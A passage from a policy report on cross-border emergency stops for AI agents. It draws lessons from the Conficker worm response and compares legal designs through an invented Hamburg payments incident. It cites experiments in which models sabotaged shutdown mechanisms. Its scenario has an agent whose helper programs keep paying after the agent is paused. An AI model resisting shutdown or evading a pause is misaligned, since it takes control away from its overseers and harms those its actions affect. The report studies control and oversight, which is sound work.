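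At about the same time, Microsoft asked Neustar, the registry for .biz, to block names. Neustar's Rodney Joffe asked ICANN to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed. On 3 February people from Microsoft, ICANN, the FBI, several security organisations and the three companies that ran the first five top-level domains met in Atlanta at a conference on threats to the domain system. The timing of the conference was a coincidence. The group agreed that researchers would produce the daily lists and registries would block the names.

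The members of the Conficker Working Group announced it on 12 February, when they already held every domain name the worm would generate over the next ten days. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author.

The Rendon Group lists thirty member organisations. None of them controlled enough to contain the worm alone:

| Participant | What it controlled |
|---|---|
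| Microsoft | The repair for Windows and a tool for removing the worm |
| Researchers, such as those at SRI International | Analysis of the worm's code, which produced the lists of names |
| Registries | Whether anyone could register a listed name |
| Registrars, which sell names to the public | Accounts of customers who already owned a listed name |
| ICANN | Fees and contracts for domains such as .com, and contacts with national registries |
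| Antivirus companies | Detection and removal on their customers' machines |
| Georgia Tech, a university | Central storage for data on the infected machines |

The data came from "sinkholes", servers to which the group pointed the domain names it had registered. Whenever an infected machine contacted one of these domains, a sinkhole recorded the machine's network address. Rival companies were willing to pool their records at Georgia Tech because they regarded it as neutral.

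### A hundred countries in three weeks

Version C was due to start using its longer list on 1 April, which left less than three weeks to bring in registries from more than 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all of them, and some of its contact details were wrong or led to someone without authority to act. ICANN sent each registry an explanation of the threat and a list of the names to block. Some companies could cover several countries at once. Afilias, for example, ran the domains of about a dozen, including India and Honduras.

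Most national registries agreed to help. Some would not block names without a court order, and Piscitello points out that even a day's delay matters when the list changes daily. A few said domestic rules did not allow what the group was asking, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. In February, members had worried about getting China to block the .cn names in version B, but the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday.

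The group also had to check whether listed domains already belonged to someone. The list for 13 March included a domain owned by Southwest Airlines, whose website might have crashed under traffic from millions of infected machines. The airline redirected the domain to one of the group's sinkholes. When a listed site looked suspicious, the registry or registrar often took it down without any regulator reviewing the decision. Registries and registrars shut down a few legitimate sites by mistake but restored them quickly.

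### What the group contained

On 10 and 17 March the group failed to register two domain names (three, in another passage of the review), and the worm's author used them to upgrade more machines to version C. Nearly a million machines received the upgrade in all. The mistakes were mostly human error. Many members had other full-time jobs and did this work at night and at weekends, so they had little time to double-check the lists.

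Nothing unusual happened on 1 April. The Rendon Group reports that the members had blocked all of the worm's domain names, which may be an overstatement, since a few national registries had objected. A week later the worm's author used the direct links between version C machines to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. Blocking domains could not have prevented this. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake software, at $50 to $100 a copy.

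Fourteen of the fifteen members interviewed for the review considered the containment at least a qualified success, but they were judging their own work and also commented on the review's draft. Nobody knows what the worm's author intended. Some members thought the publicity had scared the author off, and one suspected that the whole botnet was a diversion from other malware.

Comparing the versions gives stronger evidence. The worm's author reached the machines with version C by a route the group could not block, and used them for fraud. Far more machines had versions A and B, which still depended on domains, and the author is not known to have reached those machines again after March.

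### Machines that stayed infected

A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers were still infected with version A or B. Members called their effort to remove it an "absolute failure". They could see the addresses of infected machines but had no authority to repair those machines. Microsoft's fix did not reach owners who never updated Windows, and many people with pirated copies avoided updates.

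Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole records to measure how fast the infections disappeared in 62 countries. In the median country, the number of infected machines *t* weeks after the peak followed roughly this curve:

$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{-0.009t}$$

Fifty-two weeks after the Conficker botnet peaked, the number of infected machines was still 63% of its peak. In many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the market share of the old Windows versions it ran on, so infected users were replacing their systems later than other people. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

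Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national programmes in which internet providers warned customers with infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on the speed of the clean-up. The comparison included so few of these countries that it could have missed a modest effect. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened.

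Internet providers had little reason to contact customers whose machines were infected. They could match an address to a customer, but they would have to pay to send warnings about a botnet that others had already neutralised. Two North American providers that did contact customers said some ignored repeated warnings or soon caught the worm again. The infected machines were still a danger, though. About 15% of the addresses in GameoverZeus, a newer botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records, or 6% when the researchers compared the records day by day.

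### Volunteers and governments

The US government contributed little as an institution. One member described its role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", which was somewhat unfair because the FBI attended the Atlanta meeting and government money paid for SRI's research. But US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, joined the mailing list only about six weeks after Atlanta. Members passed information to agencies through personal contacts and mostly got nothing back. Some found their research copied word for word in classified briefings, without credit.

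In May 2009 President Obama criticised the "disorganized response to Conficker", which members took to mean the response of federal agencies. They disagreed about whether the government should have done more. Several thought American leadership would have made it harder to work with other countries, and sharing data with China was already causing arguments within the group. But they agreed on the need for stronger law enforcement, since blocking domain names could not identify the worm's author or lead to an arrest.

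No law or contract obliged the members to take part. One member recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit". Making decisions by consensus kept competing companies in the group, but nobody could assign a task and insist that it got done. Several members thought a paid staff of two to five people would have helped with the daily checking, although some doubted it would have prevented the March mistakes.

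Volunteers also get tired. Nearly all the national registries agreed to keep blocking domain names until the end of 2009, but some later said they would stop blocking the ones for version C. ICANN had waived its fees, but the registries still had to pay their own staff. Members disagreed about whether they could have handled two such worms at once. One thought they had already tried and failed, because another botnet, Zeus, had grown so large while everyone was working on Conficker.

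ICANN has since created a formal procedure for registries to request contract waivers during a security emergency. Piscitello wants such arrangements to support volunteers rather than replace them, because some people can take part only informally.

### When the system belongs to a member

Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009) describes the group as a possible template for later cooperation. That template would suit an AI incident with an outside attacker, such as a criminal gang running an open-weight model. The group's members were often competitors, but none of them earned money from the worm. They argued about who got credit in the press and whether companies could use the sinkhole data to sell clean-up services. Those arguments are much easier to settle than one about switching off a member's main product.

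Joining also took fairly little money or effort, at least at first, because most registrars did not charge for the names and each member did work it already knew how to do. Personal trust saved time too, since many founders knew one another. One member guessed that 80 to 90% of the same people would turn up in other efforts against malware. Trust was harder to maintain once the mailing list grew to 300 people and some feared that the worm's author was reading it. Relying on acquaintances also left out useful people, including a researcher who joined more than a month late because nobody had invited them.

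Microsoft's position partly resembled an AI laboratory's, since the flaw was in its own product. But repairing Windows helped its customers and protected its reputation, and nobody asked it to stop selling Windows. A laboratory that withdraws a model loses revenue, perhaps to rivals in the same coalition. Those rivals might be too quick to call for a stop, and the laboratory would have reason to suspect their motives.

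The events of June 2026 suggest that a request may not be enough. By David Sacks' account, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only when ordered to. OpenAI did delay GPT-5.6 on request, and Perez notes that the delay rested on voluntary agreements, but OpenAI had not yet released the model, so it had fewer customers to disappoint. It was also dealing with a government that had just shown it could issue an order, a threat that a coalition of companies cannot make.

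Mehta proposes independent working groups, including one for loss of control, which would stop a laboratory from judging its own case. Current arrangements among AI companies include no such group. Even if they did, someone would need the power to make the laboratory act on the group's findings.

A coalition could take some measures without the laboratory's consent. The registries contained much of Conficker without touching an infected machine, and banks, cloud companies and websites could likewise refuse requests from a dangerous agent. But they would have to know what to block. Researchers could predict Conficker's domains because anyone could obtain a copy of the worm and reverse-engineer it. With a hosted model, only the laboratory may have records showing what its agents are doing and which accounts they use. Simon reports that the most detailed data remains sealed even after the Hugging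 Face investigation.

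## The cases compared and applied to one AI incident

The Conficker volunteers had to persuade each registry whose help they needed, whereas the US government took Fable 5 offline with one letter. The table compares all nine cases on the five questions that any arrangement has to settle.

| Case | Who may start | Who must obey | How fast | If someone refuses | Who decides on a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
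| Hugging Face intrusion | Each company, on its own systems | Nobody outside that company | Four days at Hugging Face; over five hours at OpenAI after its alert of 19 July | No AI-specific sanction | Each company |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | Anthropic | Under 90 minutes | Criminal and civil penalties | The government, in stages |
| EU AI Act | Deployer, provider, national authority or Commission | The company that has the duty | From "immediately" to 15 working days | The authority restricts the system itself; fines | Nobody named |
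| Agreements among AI companies | Each operator | Nobody else | Reports within days | No penalty | Each operator's senior leaders |
| Cross-border insolvency | Debtor or creditor, through a court | Creditors in nearly every EU state | From the moment the proceeding opens | Local courts enforce the order | The courts supervising each proceeding |
| Group insolvency | Any of the group's practitioners, through a court | Nobody, though participants must give reasons | At least a month | The practitioner carries on alone | Each company's own court |
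| Bank failure | Home authority, or a host authority locally | The bank, its owners and its contract partners | A weekend | The authority acts without the owners' consent | The authority; the stay on contracts expires by itself |
| Takata recall | Manufacturer or NHTSA | Takata and the car makers, but not car owners | Months to years | Penalties for companies | The manufacturer, car by car |
| Conficker worm | Any volunteer | Nobody | Days to weeks | The group asks again | Nobody; blocking lasted as long as the registries agreed |

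In every AI case, whoever held the controls had to carry out the stop, even when a government had ordered it. An authority therefore needs to know which company holds the controls to know whom to contact.

In the fastest cases, action came before objections. Anthropic could dispute the Commerce Department's letter only after complying with it, and a bank's shareholders can seek compensation only after the authority has sold their bank. An EU main insolvency proceeding takes effect abroad before anyone can appeal. Under the EU's group coordinator system, objections come first and can delay action by a month.

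Speed depends on the work required as well as on legal power. NHTSA could bind every manufacturer, but the recall still took years because somebody had to make the parts and find the cars. Most registries in more than 100 countries joined the Conficker volunteers within three weeks, even though the volunteers couldn't compel them, because blocking a domain name was easy and familiar work. Halting a hosted agent is more like blocking a domain name than replacing an airbag, so willing companies could do it quickly if they knew what to block.

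The cases offer the least guidance on restarting. A repaired car goes back on the road, and a bank stay ends on a fixed date. The Fable 5 case is the only one in which a government and a company worked out a staged return, and they had to improvise it.

### What usually prevents a stop

Perez's incident study also shows who stops harmful AI systems, and what is missing when nobody does. He used the May 2026 snapshot of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, which contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He developed his coding rules on 80 of them, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently code the other 1,400. The two language models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system and, if nothing did, what stopping it would have required. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left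 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or 80%. An apology, a later patch or a lawsuit did not count as a stop. Of the other 241 cases, companies withdrew their own product in 76, regulators acted in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, roughly what people mean by a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but either legal authority or the technology was missing:

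| Kind of harm or system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a person | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The overall legal share, 506 of the 632 cases, depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing is a cross-border duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. Perez accepts that a reader could classify many of them that way, because nobody can reliably screen such content in advance.

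In 80% of cases the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez settled the disagreements using rules fixed before that stage and his own judgement. He also rechecked 24 cases, mostly harder ones, on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The database contains only reported incidents, so it probably misses many stops that prevented harm.

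The study provides little evidence about agents whose model, program and servers belong to different companies. Only 120 of the incidents involved agentic systems, and the 30 technical gaps among them came from 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. Unlike an agent with several owners, a driverless car or a security robot is usually under one company's control.

### Perez's proposed duties

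Perez wants to close both the legal and the technical gap. Under his proposal, every party that controls an interruption site would have to maintain the capacity to halt the agent there and use it when ordered. In an emergency, the agency that oversees the system could issue an order to cloud companies, model hosts and the services that carry an agent's requests to its tools, requiring them to interrupt a specified activity. The order would have to be necessary to avert serious and imminent harm.

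Each order would include reasons, disturb other users as little as possible, and lapse after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. It would also set the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the companies have met them. Because no single party controls every site, Perez also wants everyone whose cooperation the stop requires to agree to a binding interruption plan before anyone deploys the agent.

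Such a plan would be hard to keep up to date, because a deployer can add a tool or switch models in an afternoon. The emergency orders also depend on an agency having power over all the companies, and Perez leaves aside how far an order should reach into other countries.

### A Friday night in four countries

No published work appears to apply insolvency law's model of main and secondary proceedings to AI, so testing the idea requires an invented incident and rules, and assumed response times.

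A company in Hamburg buys medicines for sixty hospitals in Germany, Poland and Malaysia. Its AI agent orders the medicines and pays for them from accounts the hospitals fund in advance. The agent uses a model from a Californian laboratory and runs on rented servers in Ireland. A payment service in Singapore carries out the transfers, holding each one for two hours in case it needs to be cancelled. Perez recommends delays like this for irreversible actions.

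At 21:00 on Friday, Hamburg time, the agent misreads a notice about a supplier's new bank details and starts paying old invoices again. It is noon in California and 03:00 on Saturday in Singapore. To work faster, the agent has started forty helper programs on other Irish servers, and together they pay out €1 million an hour.

At 22:00 a hospital in Kraków finds its account almost empty and phones Hamburg. At 22:30 the engineer on duty confirms the fault and pauses the agent, but the pause does not reach the helpers, which keep paying.

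The laboratory's logs show the helpers' network addresses, which the cloud company can use to freeze the right servers. Freezing them stops the programs without erasing their memory. The payment service can block new transfers and cancel those from the past two hours, but only the Hamburg company knows which payments are genuine. Somebody must also order Monday's insulin and dialysis fluid by 06:00, or some hospitals will run short.

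If the payment service blocks and cancels transfers *t* hours after the fault began, the loss in millions of euros is:

$$L = \max(0,\ t-2)$$

If the payment service does nothing and the cloud company freezes the helpers after *t* hours, every transfer already sent goes through and the loss is *t* million euros.

If a treaty makes the German authority the **main authority**, Germany issues a single order to block the payments, copy the logs and freeze the helpers, in that sequence. The other states recognise the order automatically, as EU states recognise a main insolvency proceeding. Their authorities, the secondary ones, pass it to the local companies and keep narrower powers, such as protecting the cloud company's other customers.

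Under **parallel proceedings**, each authority gives orders only to companies in its own country. The authorities sign a protocol in advance that obliges them to pass on warnings immediately and agree on the sequence of their orders.

Under **contractual stays**, all four companies have accepted a standard clause like the one ISDA wrote for derivatives. A signed notice from the deployer or an authority starts a 48-hour stay. The payment service must then hold transfers, the laboratory must hand over the addresses, and the cloud company must freeze the servers. Nobody may delete logs or restart the agent.

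| Hamburg time | Main authority | Parallel proceedings | Contractual stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:40 | Company prepares its report | Company prepares its report | Company sends the notice |
| 22:50 | Company reports to the German authority | Company reports to the German authority | Payment service blocks transfers |
| 23:00 | German authority checks the facts | German authority warns the other three | Laboratory looks up the addresses |
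| 23:15 | Checks continue | Each authority contacts its company | Cloud company freezes the helpers |
| 23:30 | German authority issues the order | Payment service blocks transfers | – |
| 23:45 | Other authorities pass it on | Cloud company freezes the helpers | – |
| 00:00 | Payment service blocks transfers | – | – |
| 00:30 | Cloud company freezes the helpers | – | – |
| **Loss** | €1m | €0.5m | None |
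| **Loss if nobody in Singapore acts** | €3.5m | €2.75m | €2.25m |

The contractual stay is fastest because the payment service's computers can act on the notice without waiting for an official. Parallel proceedings need a decision in Singapore, and the main authority needs a decision in Germany that Singapore then passes on. Different assumptions could change the ranking. For example, if Singapore's authority spent an extra hour checking the facts itself, parallel proceedings would be slower than a main authority, whose order Singapore would have to pass on without review.

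A refusal in Singapore adds more than €2 million to the loss under each design, but the agent still stops, because the cloud company can freeze the helpers. If the cloud company refused as well, under either public design the Irish authority could force it to act. Under the contract alone, the Hamburg company could sue for damages, but probably long after the money had gone. The clause also binds only those who accepted it, so if the helpers had paid through a second service that had not accepted it, the stay would not have affected those payments.

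### Which country should lead

Germany led in this example because the deployer has its office there, but a treaty could instead give the lead to the country of the model provider, the servers or the harm. Insolvency law's test for a company's centre helps with this choice. Outsiders must be able to tell where the centre is, and the company should not be able to move it at short notice.

Server location does worst on this test. The hospitals cannot see where the program runs, and the Hamburg company could move it to another country within minutes. Ireland would also have to lead the response for many agents whose owners and victims had no other connection with the country. But the Irish authority is well placed to preserve evidence, which would suit a secondary proceeding.

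The authority where the harm occurs has a better claim to lead, since it has the most reason to act. But the accounts belong to hospitals in three countries, and at 22:00 only the Kraków hospital has noticed a problem, so the lead might have to move as other victims come forward. The Polish authority should be able to start the response and take temporary protective measures, as any authority concerned can under the GDPR, without having to run the whole operation.

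The model provider's state has jurisdiction over a company on which many agents depend, and the events of June showed how quickly such a state can act. In this incident, however, the model is not faulty. The hospitals don't know which model the Hamburg company uses, and an agent that switched models would also switch its lead authority. A few countries, above all the United States, would lead most of the world's responses.

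The deployer's home state is the best default. The hospitals know whom they hired, and the deployer, the Hamburg company, deals with all the others and can tell real orders from false ones. Presuming that its home state is where it has its registered office, with insolvency law's exception for recent moves, would make it harder to shop for a lenient authority. But the deployer may want to delay reporting the incident, because the hospitals will probably claim their losses from it, so others must be able to report it too.

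This default cannot work when nobody knows who the deployer is, as at Hugging Face. The state that received the first report could then coordinate until the deployer is identified. The default also works badly if a faulty model update affects 500 deployers in forty countries, because forty authorities would each claim to lead. Such a case would resemble the Takata recall, in which one supplier's defect ended up in many companies' products. The laboratory's state should then take over.

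Two states may still both claim the lead. Insolvency law gives it to whichever state opened proceedings first and lets the courts resolve the dispute, which took more than two years in the Eurofood case. For an AI incident, the first authority to open a proceeding could lead for a fixed period, perhaps 72 hours, and the states could argue about jurisdiction afterwards.

### Forged and mistaken orders

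Perez argues that a company that receives an order must verify both the sender's identity and the sender's authority to demand that particular measure. Attackers can also target the stop mechanism itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely.

The check should also be independent of the agent. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's. The tests were artificial, but they are a good reason to send orders to the companies that hold the controls rather than to the agent.

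The risk from a forged order differs between the designs:

- **Main authority:** companies have only one sender to verify, but someone who stole the authority's digital key could halt agents in every state that recognises its orders.
- **Parallel proceedings:** a forger would have to deceive several offices, and a mistake by one authority would stop at its own border.
- **Contractual stays:** thousands of deployers would hold keys, some of them badly protected. The clause should therefore let a deployer stop only its own agent.

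California's rules for oil refineries sensibly let any employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, but give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order it. Similarly, the hospital in Kraków should be able to raise the alarm, but not to freeze the payments of fifty-nine others.

Some mistakes will happen anyway. Suppose the engineer in Hamburg were wrong and the payments were genuine. Holding them for a few hours would annoy the suppliers, but deleting the helper programs might destroy work that nobody could recover. Companies could therefore take reversible measures as soon as they had checked the signature, but call a number listed in the plan before doing anything permanent. If an order proved unjustified, the authority could compensate those who lost money, as bank resolution law does for creditors left worse off than they would have been in a liquidation.

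### Medicines, logs and costs

By 00:30 the payments have stopped in all three designs, but nobody has ordered Monday's medicines. The German authority's order could also cover the medicines, though the authority may not know what the Malaysian hospitals need. Under parallel proceedings, Malaysia might be left out, because the protocol is between the four states whose companies control the agent. The contracts have a similar gap, because the hospitals are not parties to the clause.

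Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a defined minimum service running when an AI system stops. Here that might mean having staff in Hamburg who have telephones and an offline list of standing orders, and who have practised placing those orders by hand. The emergency clause would also have to preserve their access to the suppliers' ordering sites.

Investigators will want to know why the agent misread the notice. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, warns that confidentiality clauses typically keep companies in a supply chain from seeing one another's data. Nobody can then trace whether a fault arose in the model, its later adaptation or its use. A main authority could order all four companies to preserve their records in the same form. Under parallel proceedings, one careless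 order could destroy evidence, such as an order from the Irish authority to switch the servers off rather than freeze them. A contractual duty to keep logs works only if it also overrides the confidentiality clauses. Perez would store essential records where the agent cannot change them.

A main authority would be expensive to create, since it needs a treaty and staff on call at night, but each further incident would cost relatively little. Parallel proceedings involve four sets of officials and possibly lawyers, which is reasonable for an incident that loses €1 million an hour but not for one in which an agent buys too much fish. Contractual stays are cheapest for small incidents, especially if everyone uses the same text. In a practical combination, the contract would trigger the stop, and an authority would act only if a company refused or the agent used a service outside the agreement.

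### Who may restart the agent

By 10:00 on Saturday the Hamburg company has fixed the fault and wants its agent back. The frozen helpers still hold 200 unsent payments, which will go out if the cloud company unfreezes the helpers before anyone clears the queue.

A main authority could withhold permission until every company had finished its checks. Under parallel proceedings, Singapore might lift its block after hearing from Germany that the fault was fixed, without knowing about the queue in Ireland. The protocol should therefore let each authority keep its block until all of them agree, and set a deadline for any authority that objects to give its reasons.

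The contractual stay ends at 22:40 on Sunday whether or not anyone has cleared the queue. A short, automatic expiry suits banks because their trading partners only regain the right to end a contract, but an agent may regain the ability to spend money when its stay expires.

Perez's emergency orders would also lapse unless the agency renewed them. Time limits are a useful protection against an authority that wants to keep a company offline for political reasons. One solution is to let the order expire but leave the Hamburg company with a separate duty not to restart until it has shown the others that:

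- the corrected agent reads the supplier's notice properly in a test
- somebody has found all forty helpers and emptied their queues
- the hospitals and the payment service agree on which transfers were false
- the companies have copied the logs
- someone outside the Hamburg company has confirmed these points.

The agent could return in stages, as Fable 5 did. It might first draft orders for a person to approve, then make small payments, and regain its full spending limit after a week without errors. If the companies disagreed about whether it was ready, an authority would have to decide. Otherwise, the laboratory or the payment service might use its veto to win better terms.

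### When other countries should become involved

The Hamburg incident crosses borders from the start but falls far below some official thresholds. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules on computer failures in finance set much lower ones, including 100,000 affected clients, two affected member states or losses above €100,000.

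Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination, only an alert to other countries, or no international response. Some events would trigger coordination before anyone is hurt, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control of its system. This idea comes from the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Other incidents would trigger coordination only if they caused severe harm and required containment across borders. Small incidents with a common cause would be counted together, so thousands of minor cases can add up to a serious one.

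They tried the criteria on ten incidents and found that five needed coordination, two needed an alert and three needed no response. Because they chose the incidents and were testing their own criteria, the exercise is better for finding weak points than for proving reliability. For example, they classed the deepfakes made with Grok as needing coordination, although the deepfakes did not reach the required severity in any single category of harm.

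The Hamburg incident would probably lead only to an alert, yet a company in Singapore has to act within two hours to prevent any loss. Severity is therefore a poor test of whether to contact someone abroad. It should be enough that a foreign company controls something others need for the stop. Compulsory measures could require that serious harm is likely before the local authority can finish its own inquiry. Full international coordination could be reserved for the events on Gomez and colleagues' immediate list, or for one fault that affects many deployers.

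Existing reporting deadlines are too slow for this. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare several in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

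Many countries also lack basic arrangements for handling AI incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a Chinese-led group with foreign contributors, assesses 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border information exchange and joint exercises were among the clearest gaps. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response to such incidents, and recommends that developers set escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

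### Rival states

Rival states may refuse to act on one another's orders. If a US authority ordered a halt to an agent running in China, Chinese officials might suspect an attempt to damage a competitor or obtain its logs. American officials would be just as suspicious of an order from Beijing. Even friendly jurisdictions disagree about how far their orders should reach. Perez notes that Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide order to remove search results, whereas the EU's highest court declined to require one.

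There is some common ground. Zhang and colleagues report that Chinese guidance divides incidents into four levels of severity and the response into four phases, from prevention to recovery. Chinese, European and US state rules recognise many of the same dangers, including loss of control. But the convergence they describe mostly concerns precautions developers take in advance, which Zhang and colleagues compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Countries can require similar precautions without agreeing to help each other respond to an incident.

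The objection is strongest against having a main authority, because its orders have no effect abroad unless they are recognized there. Parallel proceedings require less from rival states, because each government decides for itself what to order. A contractual stay needs no government's agreement, but a government can still forbid a company to comply. Even rival states might accept a minimal duty to name an office that answers at any hour and can confirm whether the agent is still running on their territory. The office's answer might be false, so other states would still have to watch for new payments or break-ins.

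If the payment service were in an uncooperative country, the cloud company could still act from Ireland to stop the agent, but with the higher losses shown in the timetable. If the model, the servers and the payment service were all in that country, no outside authority could halt the agent. But the hospitals could stop refilling their accounts, and other companies could refuse the agent's requests, much as Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents while they were still running.
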